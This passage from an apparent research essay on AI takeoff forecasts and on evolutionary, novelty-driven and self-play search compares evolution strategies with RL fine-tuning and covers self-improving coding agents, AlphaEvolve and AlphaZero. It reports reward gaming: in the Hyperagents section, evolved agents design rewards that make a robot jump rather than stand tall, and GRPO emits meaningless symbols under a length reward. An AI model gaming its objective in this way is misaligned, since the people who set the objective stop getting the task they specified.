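His analogy removes one reason to expect a jump during training, but it doesn't imply steady progress. Byrnes expects someone to invent better learning algorithms than today's, and the next one could be a large advance. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) adds that Pope explains only part of what culture does. Science needs people to produce and share ideas, but also to select the good ones and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month would learn more mathematics without any new data, because they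 can tell which ideas make sense. In January 2025 Byrnes judged that public AI models did not do all of this to any significant degree, because what they worked out did not accumulate outside a single conversation or a new round of training. He thinks a system that did all of this could go arbitrarily far beyond existing human knowledge.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, bring back part of evolution's two-level structure. RL adjusts the model in an outer loop, and within each attempt the model searches for a solution, often with little supervision of the steps. If a long software task takes a million tokens, one attempt has about a thousandth of the steps Pope counts in a human generation. Most of what the model finds during an attempt is lost when it ends.

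Training a reasoning model with RL only partly resembles evolution. RL makes the reasoning that led to a success more likely to recur, whereas evolution cannot encode an animal's experiences in its genes. The model also starts each attempt with everything it has already learned, while a newborn animal has to start again. Pope's argument is weaker for reasoning models than for the language models of 2023, but an AI developer still wastes far less of what its systems learn than evolution did.

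### What each side expects to see

Christiano expects AI to pass through the human range slowly in most fields. In 2021 he predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and improve in small steps, with income beginning below $10 million a year and then perhaps doubling annually. He also expects AI to speed up research substantially, well before any system can transform the world by itself. A product that appeared suddenly and earned $100 billion a year would be evidence against his view. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if annual spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

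Yudkowsky makes fewer early predictions. He expects odd and powerful prototypes, jumpier progress in tools such as coding assistants, and an economy that regulation keeps close to its usual growth rate until very late. He said that 10% annual growth clearly due to AI would look like a success for Christiano's forecast, though his own model did not rule it out. The decisive system might not stand out on existing tests at first if its advantage lay in tasks that few people were measuring. Smooth benchmark trends are therefore only weak evidence against his view. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky should not claim credit for a view that yielded so few predictions in advance.

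Pope expects AI systems' range of abilities to widen as their training data does, and expects progress to speed up around the time AI contributes more to AI research than people do. Byrnes's view allows for years of steady gains followed by a sharp change once AI can learn without limit by itself. The sign of such learning would be a system that keeps improving at subjects such as law or military strategy, where no program can check the answers, without more human work to learn from.

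## Experiments that compare gradient training with evolutionary search

Researchers can train neural networks on the same objective, once with gradients and once by evolutionary search, and compare the results. Nobody can check how a different kind of search would have done in place of human evolution, because it happened only once.

### How an evolution strategy works

Most of the recent experiments use an evolution strategy (ES). One round has four steps:

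1. Make N copies of the network and add a different small random change, ε, to the parameters of each copy.
2. Run each copy on the task and record its score.
3. Subtract the average score from each copy's score and divide by the standard deviation. The result, Z, is positive for copies that beat the average and negative for the rest.
4. Multiply each copy's ε by its Z, average the results, and move the original network a small step in that direction.

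In symbols,

new parameters = old parameters + α × (average of Z × ε)

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose three copies solve 40, 50 and 60 problems. Their Z values are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so the network moves towards the third copy and away from the first. The researcher then discards the copies and starts another round. An ES never needs a gradient, only the scores.

### Evolution strategies and RL in video games

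Engineers have used evolution strategies since the 1960s. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI applied one to Atari games and simulated robots. It matched A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method of the time, on most of the Atari games, but it needed 3 to 10 times as much play. For the same amount of play, it needed only about a third of the computation, partly because it doesn't trace errors back through the network. With roughly equal total computation, the evolution strategy did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

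The main advantage of evolutionary search was that it ran well in parallel. If the machines share their random seeds, each can reconstruct the changes that the others tried, so they only have to exchange scores. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

These results are compatible with the earlier argument that a random probe makes only 1/n as much progress as a gradient step, because RL has no exact gradient here either. A game returns a score, but not how that score depended on each move. An RL system estimates the gradient by trying random moves, and the noise in that estimate grows with the number of moves. An ES adds its randomness once per game, so it should do best relative to RL on long tasks where it is hard to tell which move mattered.

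### Fine-tuning language models

Earlier ES experiments used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million parameters, and most researchers assumed that the method could not handle billions. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned every parameter of models with up to 8 billion, using a population of just 30 copies per round. They compared ES with GRPO on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. GRPO is a widely used RL method in which the model answers each question several times and is trained to make the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

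Across seven models, the ES raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average and GRPO by 21. In most cases the ES matched RL's performance with less than a fifth as many training evaluations. In a separate experiment that rewarded short answers, GRPO sometimes learned to produce meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept it close to the original model. The ES did not do this, even without a penalty.

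The large lead on Countdown did not survive a second test. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same ES code against a different implementation of GRPO. Two models appear in both studies:

| Model | Study | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
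| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO did far better the second time on both models, so much of the original gap probably came from weak GRPO runs. GRPO also came out slightly ahead on nearly all the other tasks that Abdi and colleagues tried.

Later comparisons had mixed results. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found that 300 rounds of ES beat GRPO on all four tasks. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO improved single-answer accuracy more than ES when both used the same number of FLOP. The two methods seem to perform similarly, and which one does better depends on the settings.

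The ES has a clearer advantage when a model gets many attempts at each problem. Ba and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics and tested it on six sets of problems. GRPO raised its average accuracy on a single attempt from 44.1% to 47.1%, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts from 78.6% to 77.0%. The ES raised both figures, to 45.9% and 80.4%. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found the same pattern in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, where the ES usually moved ahead from about the second attempt. They attribute this to RL concentrating on answers that already succeed often and making rarer correct answers less likely. For their larger models they compared the ES with RL models that other teams had published, so the training may have differed in other ways. The pattern matters most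 for problems such as mathematical proofs, where a computer can check thousands of attempts and one success is enough.

### Why 30 copies can be enough

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles. Early in training, some of the model's 30 copies scored higher than the original. Later, all 30 usually scored lower, yet the original kept improving.

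In a space with billions of dimensions, random changes of this kind all have almost the same length. Changes of that length damage a well-tuned network, by roughly the same amount in every copy. The copies differ partly in how far each happened to move up or down the slope. An ES can use that difference because it compares the copies with one another rather than with the original.

On a straight slope with no noise in the scores, the update moves the network uphill by α on average, however many copies there are. It also moves the network sideways, in directions that do nothing for the score, by about

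α × √(n / N)

where n is the number of parameters. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the network moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as uphill. An ES can afford this only if the score hardly changes in most of the sideways directions, which is the case discussed earlier in which only a few directions matter.

Larger pretrained models seem to tolerate small populations better. Ba and colleagues found that, on school mathematics, using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the final reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.035 for a model with half a billion parameters, 0.005 for one with 1.5 billion and 0.003 for one with 3 billion. The largest model already scored about 0.9, so it had less room to show a difference.

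Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the model towards only the best copy in each round, which is closer to natural selection. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average. An ES can make progress even when all 30 copies are worse than their parent, whereas an animal population would decline if all its young were less fit than their parents. An ES is therefore more like a crude way of estimating a gradient than a model of biological evolution, and its success with language models is weak evidence about how fast animals could have evolved.

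### EGGROLL and larger populations

Testing more altered copies of the network gives a better estimate of the slope, but a standard evolution strategy runs slowly on AI chips. Most of a network's parameters are in large matrices, and each copy needs its own altered version of every matrix, so the chip spends much of its time fetching numbers that it uses only once.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, reduce this cost with a method they call EGGROLL. It builds each random change to a matrix from two thin matrices, A and B:

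E = A × Bᵀ / √r

The rank, r, is the number of columns in A and B, and it can be as low as 1. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-1 change takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The chip can also multiply by the original matrix in one efficient batch for all the copies, then add a correction for each that takes little compute. The final update can have a higher rank than the individual changes because it adds up many different ones.

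With large populations, EGGROLL trained billion-parameter models about a hundred times as fast as a standard evolution strategy, and up to 91% as fast as the chips could run the models without training them. Its largest population was over a million.

Most of the language-model tests used RWKV, a design that leaves more memory free for extra copies than the usual transformer. Given the same hardware and time, a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV model reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. EGGROLL could run 1,024 attempts at once on one chip and GRPO only 64, so part of the lead came from using memory better. On Qwen transformers the two methods performed similarly. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 13% to 30% in 12 hours on 32 chips. GRPO needed too much memory to train that model.

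### Forgetting earlier skills

Moving a model's parameters in directions that are irrelevant to a new task can be harmful, because those directions may matter for an old one. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown while tracking its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. With the ES, the model nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 rounds, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The ES moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did.

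Hoy and colleagues explain the movement as a random walk. After T rounds, the distance from the starting parameters should be about

α × √(nT / N)

They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks in turn, using 30 copies, 100 rounds per task and an α of 0.00075. The formula gives a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, while the model trained with GRPO had moved only 1.0 and 1.8. The match with the formula is so close that nearly all of the movement must have been random drift.

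Over the four tasks, the ES model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. When Hoy and colleagues ran the ES for 300 rounds per task, the model lost much of what it had learned on the earlier tasks, so stopping early helps. By their formula, larger populations should also help, since a hundred times as many copies would cut the drift tenfold for the same step size.

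Ba and colleagues dispute that drift alone causes forgetting. Their ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as the GRPO models, yet mostly kept the skills they had not trained on. The researchers suggest that the earlier model had overfitted to its training set, which had only 200 examples. But their ES models also learned less. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems used for training, ES raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 70.3% to 73.2%, while GRPO raised it to 78.1%. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 91.8% to 91.0% with ES. Training that changes a model's abilities so little is unlikely to cause much forgetting. Forgetting looks like a real risk in long ES runs on few examples, and a smaller risk in short runs with more data.

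### Training from random parameters

All of these language models had already learned from huge amounts of text by gradient descent. Sarkar and colleagues also pretrained a tiny language model from random parameters without gradients. It had 6 layers, each 256 units wide, and predicted text one character at a time. Its parameters were 8-bit whole numbers, which are awkward for gradient descent because small adjustments disappear in rounding. With 1,048,576 copies per round, its error was 3.40 bits per byte of text. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by plain gradient descent with the same amount of text per step, had an error of 3.58.

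This result is much weaker than it looks. The evolutionary run took about 180 times as many chip-hours. Developers also rarely train transformers by plain gradient descent, because refined versions such as Adam work much better. Both errors are high, since good large models need less than one bit per byte. The experiment suggests that an ES can use extra computation to learn more from the same text, which could be useful if developers run short of data. A population of two did far worse than the large populations.

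Nobody appears to have published a competitive large language model pretrained by evolutionary search. If evolutionary search still needed 180 times as much compute at the scale of the largest training runs of 2025, matching a gradient-trained run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The multiple would probably be larger, because many more directions matter in pretraining than in fine-tuning. On present evidence, evolutionary search can compete with RL at fine-tuning a model already trained by gradient descent, but it can't replace gradient descent for pretraining.

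Evolutionary search is also useful where no gradient exists. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that answers a question and, separately, a question about its own knowledge, with the objective that the two answers match. Ordinary gradient training handles each question on its own and has no gradient for the match, while an ES needs only a score for the pair. RL could in principle use such a score too. Computer programs have no gradient either, which is one reason developers have language models propose changes to them in an evolutionary loop.

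### Evolving networks that learn well

In the experiments so far, evolutionary search set the parameters of the finished network. Animals instead inherit a brain that still has a lot to learn. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a 2025 study from Princeton, imitates this arrangement. The researchers gave each network a short period of gradient training before scoring it. The best three then passed on the parameters they had before training, with random noise added. Selection therefore favoured starting points from which a network learned well, whether or not it could already do the task.

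One task was to learn which attributes belong to which things, such as that a canary can sing. After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks still performed poorly on this task before training, but they needed only 148 passes through the data to master it, compared with 1,597 for networks with ordinary random parameters.

Evolving that speed took a lot of training. If every generation had 100 networks and each trained for 100 passes, the evolution used 40 million passes to save each later learner about 1,450. The passes saved would exceed the passes used only after about 28,000 more networks had learned the task. Animal species can make up the difference because every newborn has to learn again, whereas an AI developer can train one model and copy it.

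The journal eLife published the study with two critical reviews, and the researchers have not revised it. One reviewer asked for a control that alternates brief training with random noise but leaves out selection. The omission is serious because noise alone might explain the result. The parameters started between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Without selection, 4,000 generations of noise would spread them to a standard deviation of about 0.63, roughly eleven times the original spread. Networks of this kind learn slowly when their parameters start very small, so larger parameters alone could speed up learning.

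The other reviewer pointed out that the method closely resembles earlier work, some of it by Hinton and Nowlan, and that the results probably depend heavily on settings such as the amount of training per generation. The study also evolved and tested its networks on the same task. The first reviewer suggested instead evolving them on a range of tasks and then measuring how fast they learn a particular one, which would be closer to natural selection.

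## Experiments in which a fixed objective slows the search

Whereas the comparisons of gradient training with evolutionary search varied the method for a fixed objective, other researchers have kept the method the same and varied the objective. In some of their experiments, a search that ignored the goal reached it far more often than one that pursued it. These results are the strongest evidence against the view that more pressure on one objective always speeds progress.

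### Deceptive objectives

An objective is deceptive if the steps that lead to the goal score worse on it than dead ends do. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate this with a Chinese finger trap. Pulling tightens the trap, and the way out is to push the fingers further in, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. With a deceptive objective, a search that keeps only the best scorers discards the steps it needs, and stronger pressure makes it discard them sooner.

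A fixed objective can also slow learning to walk. If an experiment scores two-legged robots by how far they travel, the best early robots may be those that fall forward the furthest. Swinging the legs rhythmically is essential for walking, but a robot that starts to do it usually falls over at once and scores badly.

### Searching for novelty in a maze

Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense the distance to nearby walls and the direction of the goal. In one version, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the goal, measured in a straight line. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, and the route to the goal passed through areas that scored much lower.

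In the other version, the networks scored for novelty:

novelty = average distance from the robot's finishing point to the k nearest earlier ones

The earlier points came from the current population and from an archive of robots that had been unusual when they were tested. A robot that stopped in a corner where many others had stopped scored close to zero, and one that reached a new part of the maze scored well, whether or not it was nearer the goal. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal only so that it could end the search. As a control, a third version chose parents at random.

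| Maze | Runs solved by seeking the goal | By seeking novelty | By random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, seeking the goal worked every time but took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. In the hard maze, seeking the goal did no better than random selection. Novelty search succeeded because it pushed robots into places they had not yet reached. Dropping the goal cannot be the whole explanation, because random selection had no objective either.

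Other tests gave similar results. *Surprise search*, a related method, rewards behaviour that differs from what recent trends would predict. In the most deceptive maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), seeking the goal failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48 and surprise search in 67. In Lehman and Stanley's walking-robot experiment, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 for robots selected by distance, and its best robot walked twice as far as the best one selected by distance.

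The experiment used straight-line distance as its objective, which is deceptive in a maze. Distance along the corridors would not have been, and an engineer with a map could have used it. But measuring that distance requires knowing the route in advance, and nobody knows the route to an ambitious goal. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its gradient is for finding a way to reach it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against scoring a search by how closely its results resemble a distant goal, but weak evidence against objectives in general.

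### Why novelty search weakens in larger spaces

When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, and goal-seeking search solved it in 2. In a closed maze, robots soon use up the places that are easy to reach, and after that they can reach a new one only by steering better. With the walls gone, a robot could score well by heading into the open in a slightly different direction from the last one, without getting any better at navigating mazes.

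In another test, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path instead of by its finishing point. This allowed vastly more ways to be different, but novelty search still solved the closed maze about as quickly, so the number of possible behaviours was not the problem by itself. They suggest this was because their method starts with small networks and adds connections gradually, so it tries simple behaviour before chaotic behaviour. Novelty search seems to need a setting in which being different takes skill. A model rewarded only for producing unfamiliar text could produce new gibberish forever, because nothing like the maze's walls limits what it can write.

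Evolution may also work better without a fixed target. Lehman and Stanley cite the argument that strong selection can block innovation, because some improvements require a series of harmful steps first. They add that a species with a new way of living escapes competition, so natural selection favours some kinds of novelty. They concede there is no evidence that evolution favours novelty as such, and biologists dispute how much of life's complexity arose without selection. But if the argument is right, some of evolution's apparent waste produced variety that a narrower search would have lacked.

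### Keeping an archive of varied solutions

Quality-diversity methods combine an objective with a search for variety. MAP-Elites, one of the best known, sorts candidates into cells by how they behave and keeps the best one in each cell. For walking robots, the cells might be combinations of speed and step height. A slow robot with a high step is then compared only with others in its cell, so a faster robot can't replace it. Go-Explore, designed for games that rarely give any reward, keeps a list of situations it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there.

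Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, measured what such an archive is worth. They set out to improve a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The language model itself stayed fixed, and only the program around it changed. Each round had four steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive of earlier agents.
2. Give a language model the records of the parent's failures and ask it for one improvement.
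3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The chance of choosing a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no offspring gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent.

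Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in Python software, and on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They then ran versions with one part changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
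| No archive, always edits the newest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive eliminated almost all of the progress, but this comparison exaggerates the value of variety. Without an archive, the program built on the newest working agent even if it was worse than its parent, so it could not undo a bad change. The version that always edited the best agent is a fairer test of selecting only for score. It recovered 17 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench, so about 10 points came from sometimes building on weaker agents. The corresponding gap on Polyglot was eight points, or four tasks out of 50.

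That smaller benefit is probably real. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The best SWE-bench agent also had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, so a search that built only on the top scorer would have skipped them. All the versions had the same fixed objective, the score on the tasks, and the archive changed only which agents the search could build on.

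### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

In the original system, people had written the procedure for suggesting improvements, and the agents could not change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents rewrite that procedure too. They ran each version five times on two tasks together: predicting whether conferences had accepted AI papers, and designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot.

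On new papers, the median score was 0.71 with the archive and zero without it. A score of zero is less bad than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero merely for giving its answers in the wrong format. The confidence interval without the archive reached 0.56, so at least one of the five runs did much better. It seems that success was possible without the archive but more reliable with it.

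The robot task contained a small case of deception. The final test was to design a reward that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. Training the robot directly on height scored 0.348, while the rewards designed by the evolved agents scored 0.372 and nearly always made the robot jump instead of stand tall. An older version that people had adapted to the task by hand often got stuck at standing tall, even though it also had an archive. An archive therefore helps a search escape dead ends but doesn't guarantee that it will.

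The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how productive its descendants are. This directly addresses deception, since an agent with a poor score can still have productive descendants. None of these systems shows that improvement can continue without limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results, which come from fixed sets of tasks and an unchanging language model.

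### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores candidates. A language model alters some of the better programs found so far, and the evaluator scores the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The system uses a fast model to produce many ideas and a stronger model to produce better ones (Google DeepMind, 2025).

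AlphaEvolve returns the best programs to the population. To stop one early success from taking over, it uses ideas from MAP-Elites and "island" methods. Island methods keep several populations apart and let them exchange members only occasionally. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes this as a balance between variety and score. Unlike the evolution strategies that make small random changes to a model's parameters, AlphaEvolve makes changes that a programmer might try, much like Turing's experimenter.

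According to DAIR.AI's guide to *AlphaEvolve*, the system found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and the best earlier method for such matrices took 49. The system also worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%, according to BestHub's *DeepMind Introduces AlphaEvolve*. AI Tech Connect's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system sped up some code used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, and that better scheduling recovered about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. In all these cases, a computer can check a candidate quickly and exactly.

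The results don't show how much the population contributed. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, a similar system with public code, with two much simpler methods. One generated many separate programs with a language model and kept the best. The other also showed the model a random selection of its earlier programs that had run without errors. Neither method favoured high-scoring programs during the search. With a budget of $20 per problem, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the second did so on six.

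The second method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine, probably with a smaller budget. It fell far short on the "kissing number" problem in 11 dimensions, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one of the same size. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while both simple methods stopped at 438. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which uses islands, beat ShinkaEvolve and another public system on six of nine problems with equal budgets. The design of the search can therefore matter, but often less than the headline results suggest.

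How people pose a problem can matter more than which search method they use. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, a further gain about twenty times as large as the first. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve's objective is fixed during a run, but its users revise it between runs.

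Newer systems differ in whether they keep a population of programs. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) set ten records for fitting circles into a shape, for $28 in total, without a population, by repeatedly asking a language model to improve a single best program. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) keeps the archives and islands, but has an agent run its own experiments on a program before submitting it for scoring.

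### Whether superhuman AI needs open-ended search

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make a broader case for variety. They call a system open-ended if what it produces stays both novel and learnable to an observer. It is novel if, however much the observer has learned, harder-to-predict results are still to come. It is learnable if studying more of the earlier results makes the later ones easier to predict. Random static on a television isn't novel in this sense, because after a while there is nothing more to learn about it. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of static is novel but not learnable.

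Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI would have to keep making discoveries that are new to people. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't do so indefinitely, because an observer who had learned the dataset could eventually predict the model's output. A bigger dataset is unlikely to teach the skill of discovery, since people rarely record how they arrive at an idea. Hughes and colleagues accept that a suitable dataset could exist, but doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. They think the fastest route is a system that forms hypotheses, tests them and learns from the results.

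This is a good argument that AI systems need a continuing supply of new experience, but a weaker one against fixed objectives. One of Hughes and colleagues' own examples of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, which kept producing strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. Its objective was always to win, and the novelty came from playing against itself, so that its opponent improved whenever it did. Another example, POET, evolves obstacle courses along with the agents that cross them, and sometimes moves an agent to a different course. Its agents eventually crossed courses that agents trained directly on them could not.

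Hughes and colleagues also expected progress from scaling up training on existing data to level off soon. Reinforcement learning has since taken on a larger role, which fits the view that models need to learn from their own attempts. But much of this training rewards fixed targets, such as a correct answer or working code, so its growth is weak evidence about whether search has to be open-ended.

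One reply is that pretraining on broad text supplies the variety. People wrote that text while pursuing many unrelated aims, so training on it exposes a model to ideas that no one pursuing a single objective would have collected. Hughes and colleagues accept part of this, since they propose using language models to generate variations and judge which ones are interesting. The success of the simple methods supports the reply, because most of their variety came from the language model.

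Gideoni and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same results. They argue that current systems are open-ended only within a problem that people have posed, and that the largest gains come from posing the problem differently. Further training can also use up a model's variety, as reinforcement learning did in the experiments by Ba and colleagues. Pretraining seems to supply enough variety for many well-posed problems, but these experiments don't show that it supplies enough for choosing which problems to solve.

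### When variety is worth its cost

Spending trials on weaker candidates leaves fewer for the best one. Suppose that reaching a goal takes two changes, and each turns up once in 1,000 trials. If the first change raises the score, a search that always builds on the best candidate needs about 2,000 trials. If the first change lowers the score, the same search discards it and has to find both changes at once, which takes about a million trials.

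A second search, which spreads its trials evenly over an archive of 100 candidates and keeps the first change whatever its score, would need about 200,000 trials whether or not the objective is deceptive. The single-objective search needs five times as many trials when the objective is deceptive, but only a hundredth as many when it isn't. The archive search's advantage grows quickly with the number of steps that don't raise the score. If three changes were needed and the score didn't rise until the last, the archive search would need about 300,000 trials and the single-objective search about a billion.

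A fixed objective is nearly sufficient for pretraining. Learning a little more grammar or a few more facts usually lowers the prediction error immediately, and the gradient gives the direction of improvement. Speeding up a program is often similar. Variety is more useful in research where the early steps look like failures, provided some test can separate useful novelty from noise. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and an objective to refine it. Fast progress on tasks with an informative score is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will make discoveries that require many unpromising steps, unless developers also spend compute on continuing to explore alternatives.

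## Experiments on how capability grows with compute

Researchers can also hold the method and the objective fixed and vary only the compute. The results show how much extra search improves capability, and when further search starts to add little.

### Learning to win at board games

Board games are the cleanest case because winning is exactly what the engineers want, and a computer can tell who has won. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 from the rules alone, without studying human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle that repeats throughout training:

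1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses these estimates to look ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations.
2. Gradient descent trains the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the eventual winner.
3. The better network guides the next round of search, which finds better moves for the network to learn from.

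After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, although that version had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

AlphaGo Zero learned in days because it could play games so quickly. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days, but it played 4.9 million games in the first three. At an hour a game, one person would need about 560 years of continuous play to play that many.

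The objective mattered as well as the compute. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate expert players. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. Two improvements to the network's design also added about 600 Elo points each, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

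AlphaZero applied the same approach to three games, with the results that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, report:

| Game | Training time | First milestone | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Passed the champion program Stockfish after 4 hours | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 12 hours | Passed the champion program Elmo after 2 hours | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
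| Go | 13 days | Passed the program that beat Lee Sedol after 30 hours | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

These times are short partly because DeepMind used so many machines. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the preliminary version, in which 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. Nine hours on that many chips is about five years on one.

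DeepMind may not have made the best use of its compute when training AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) measured how playing strength grew with compute in two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago. If the same pattern holds for Go and chess, networks up to a hundred times larger would have played better after the same training time. Both DeepMind systems improved very little late in training, which is a sign that their networks were too small for the compute used to train them.

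### Training compared with search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to measure how strength at Hex depends on compute. In Hex, two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Between random and perfect play, strength rose smoothly, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board needed about 120,000 times as much as a 3×3 board.

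Jones notes that a simple contest would give the same two-thirds result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. Perhaps training gives each program a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, though Jones accepts that the match may be a coincidence.

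He also measured how far training can replace search during play. On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times the training compute played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Search improves the choice in one position. Training has to improve play across all positions, so it takes more compute at first, but its benefits carry over to every later game. Ten times the training adds nine times the original training compute and saves 14/15 of the search compute, so it reduces total compute once the program would otherwise spend more than about 9.6 times its original training compute on playing.

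### The Chinchilla law

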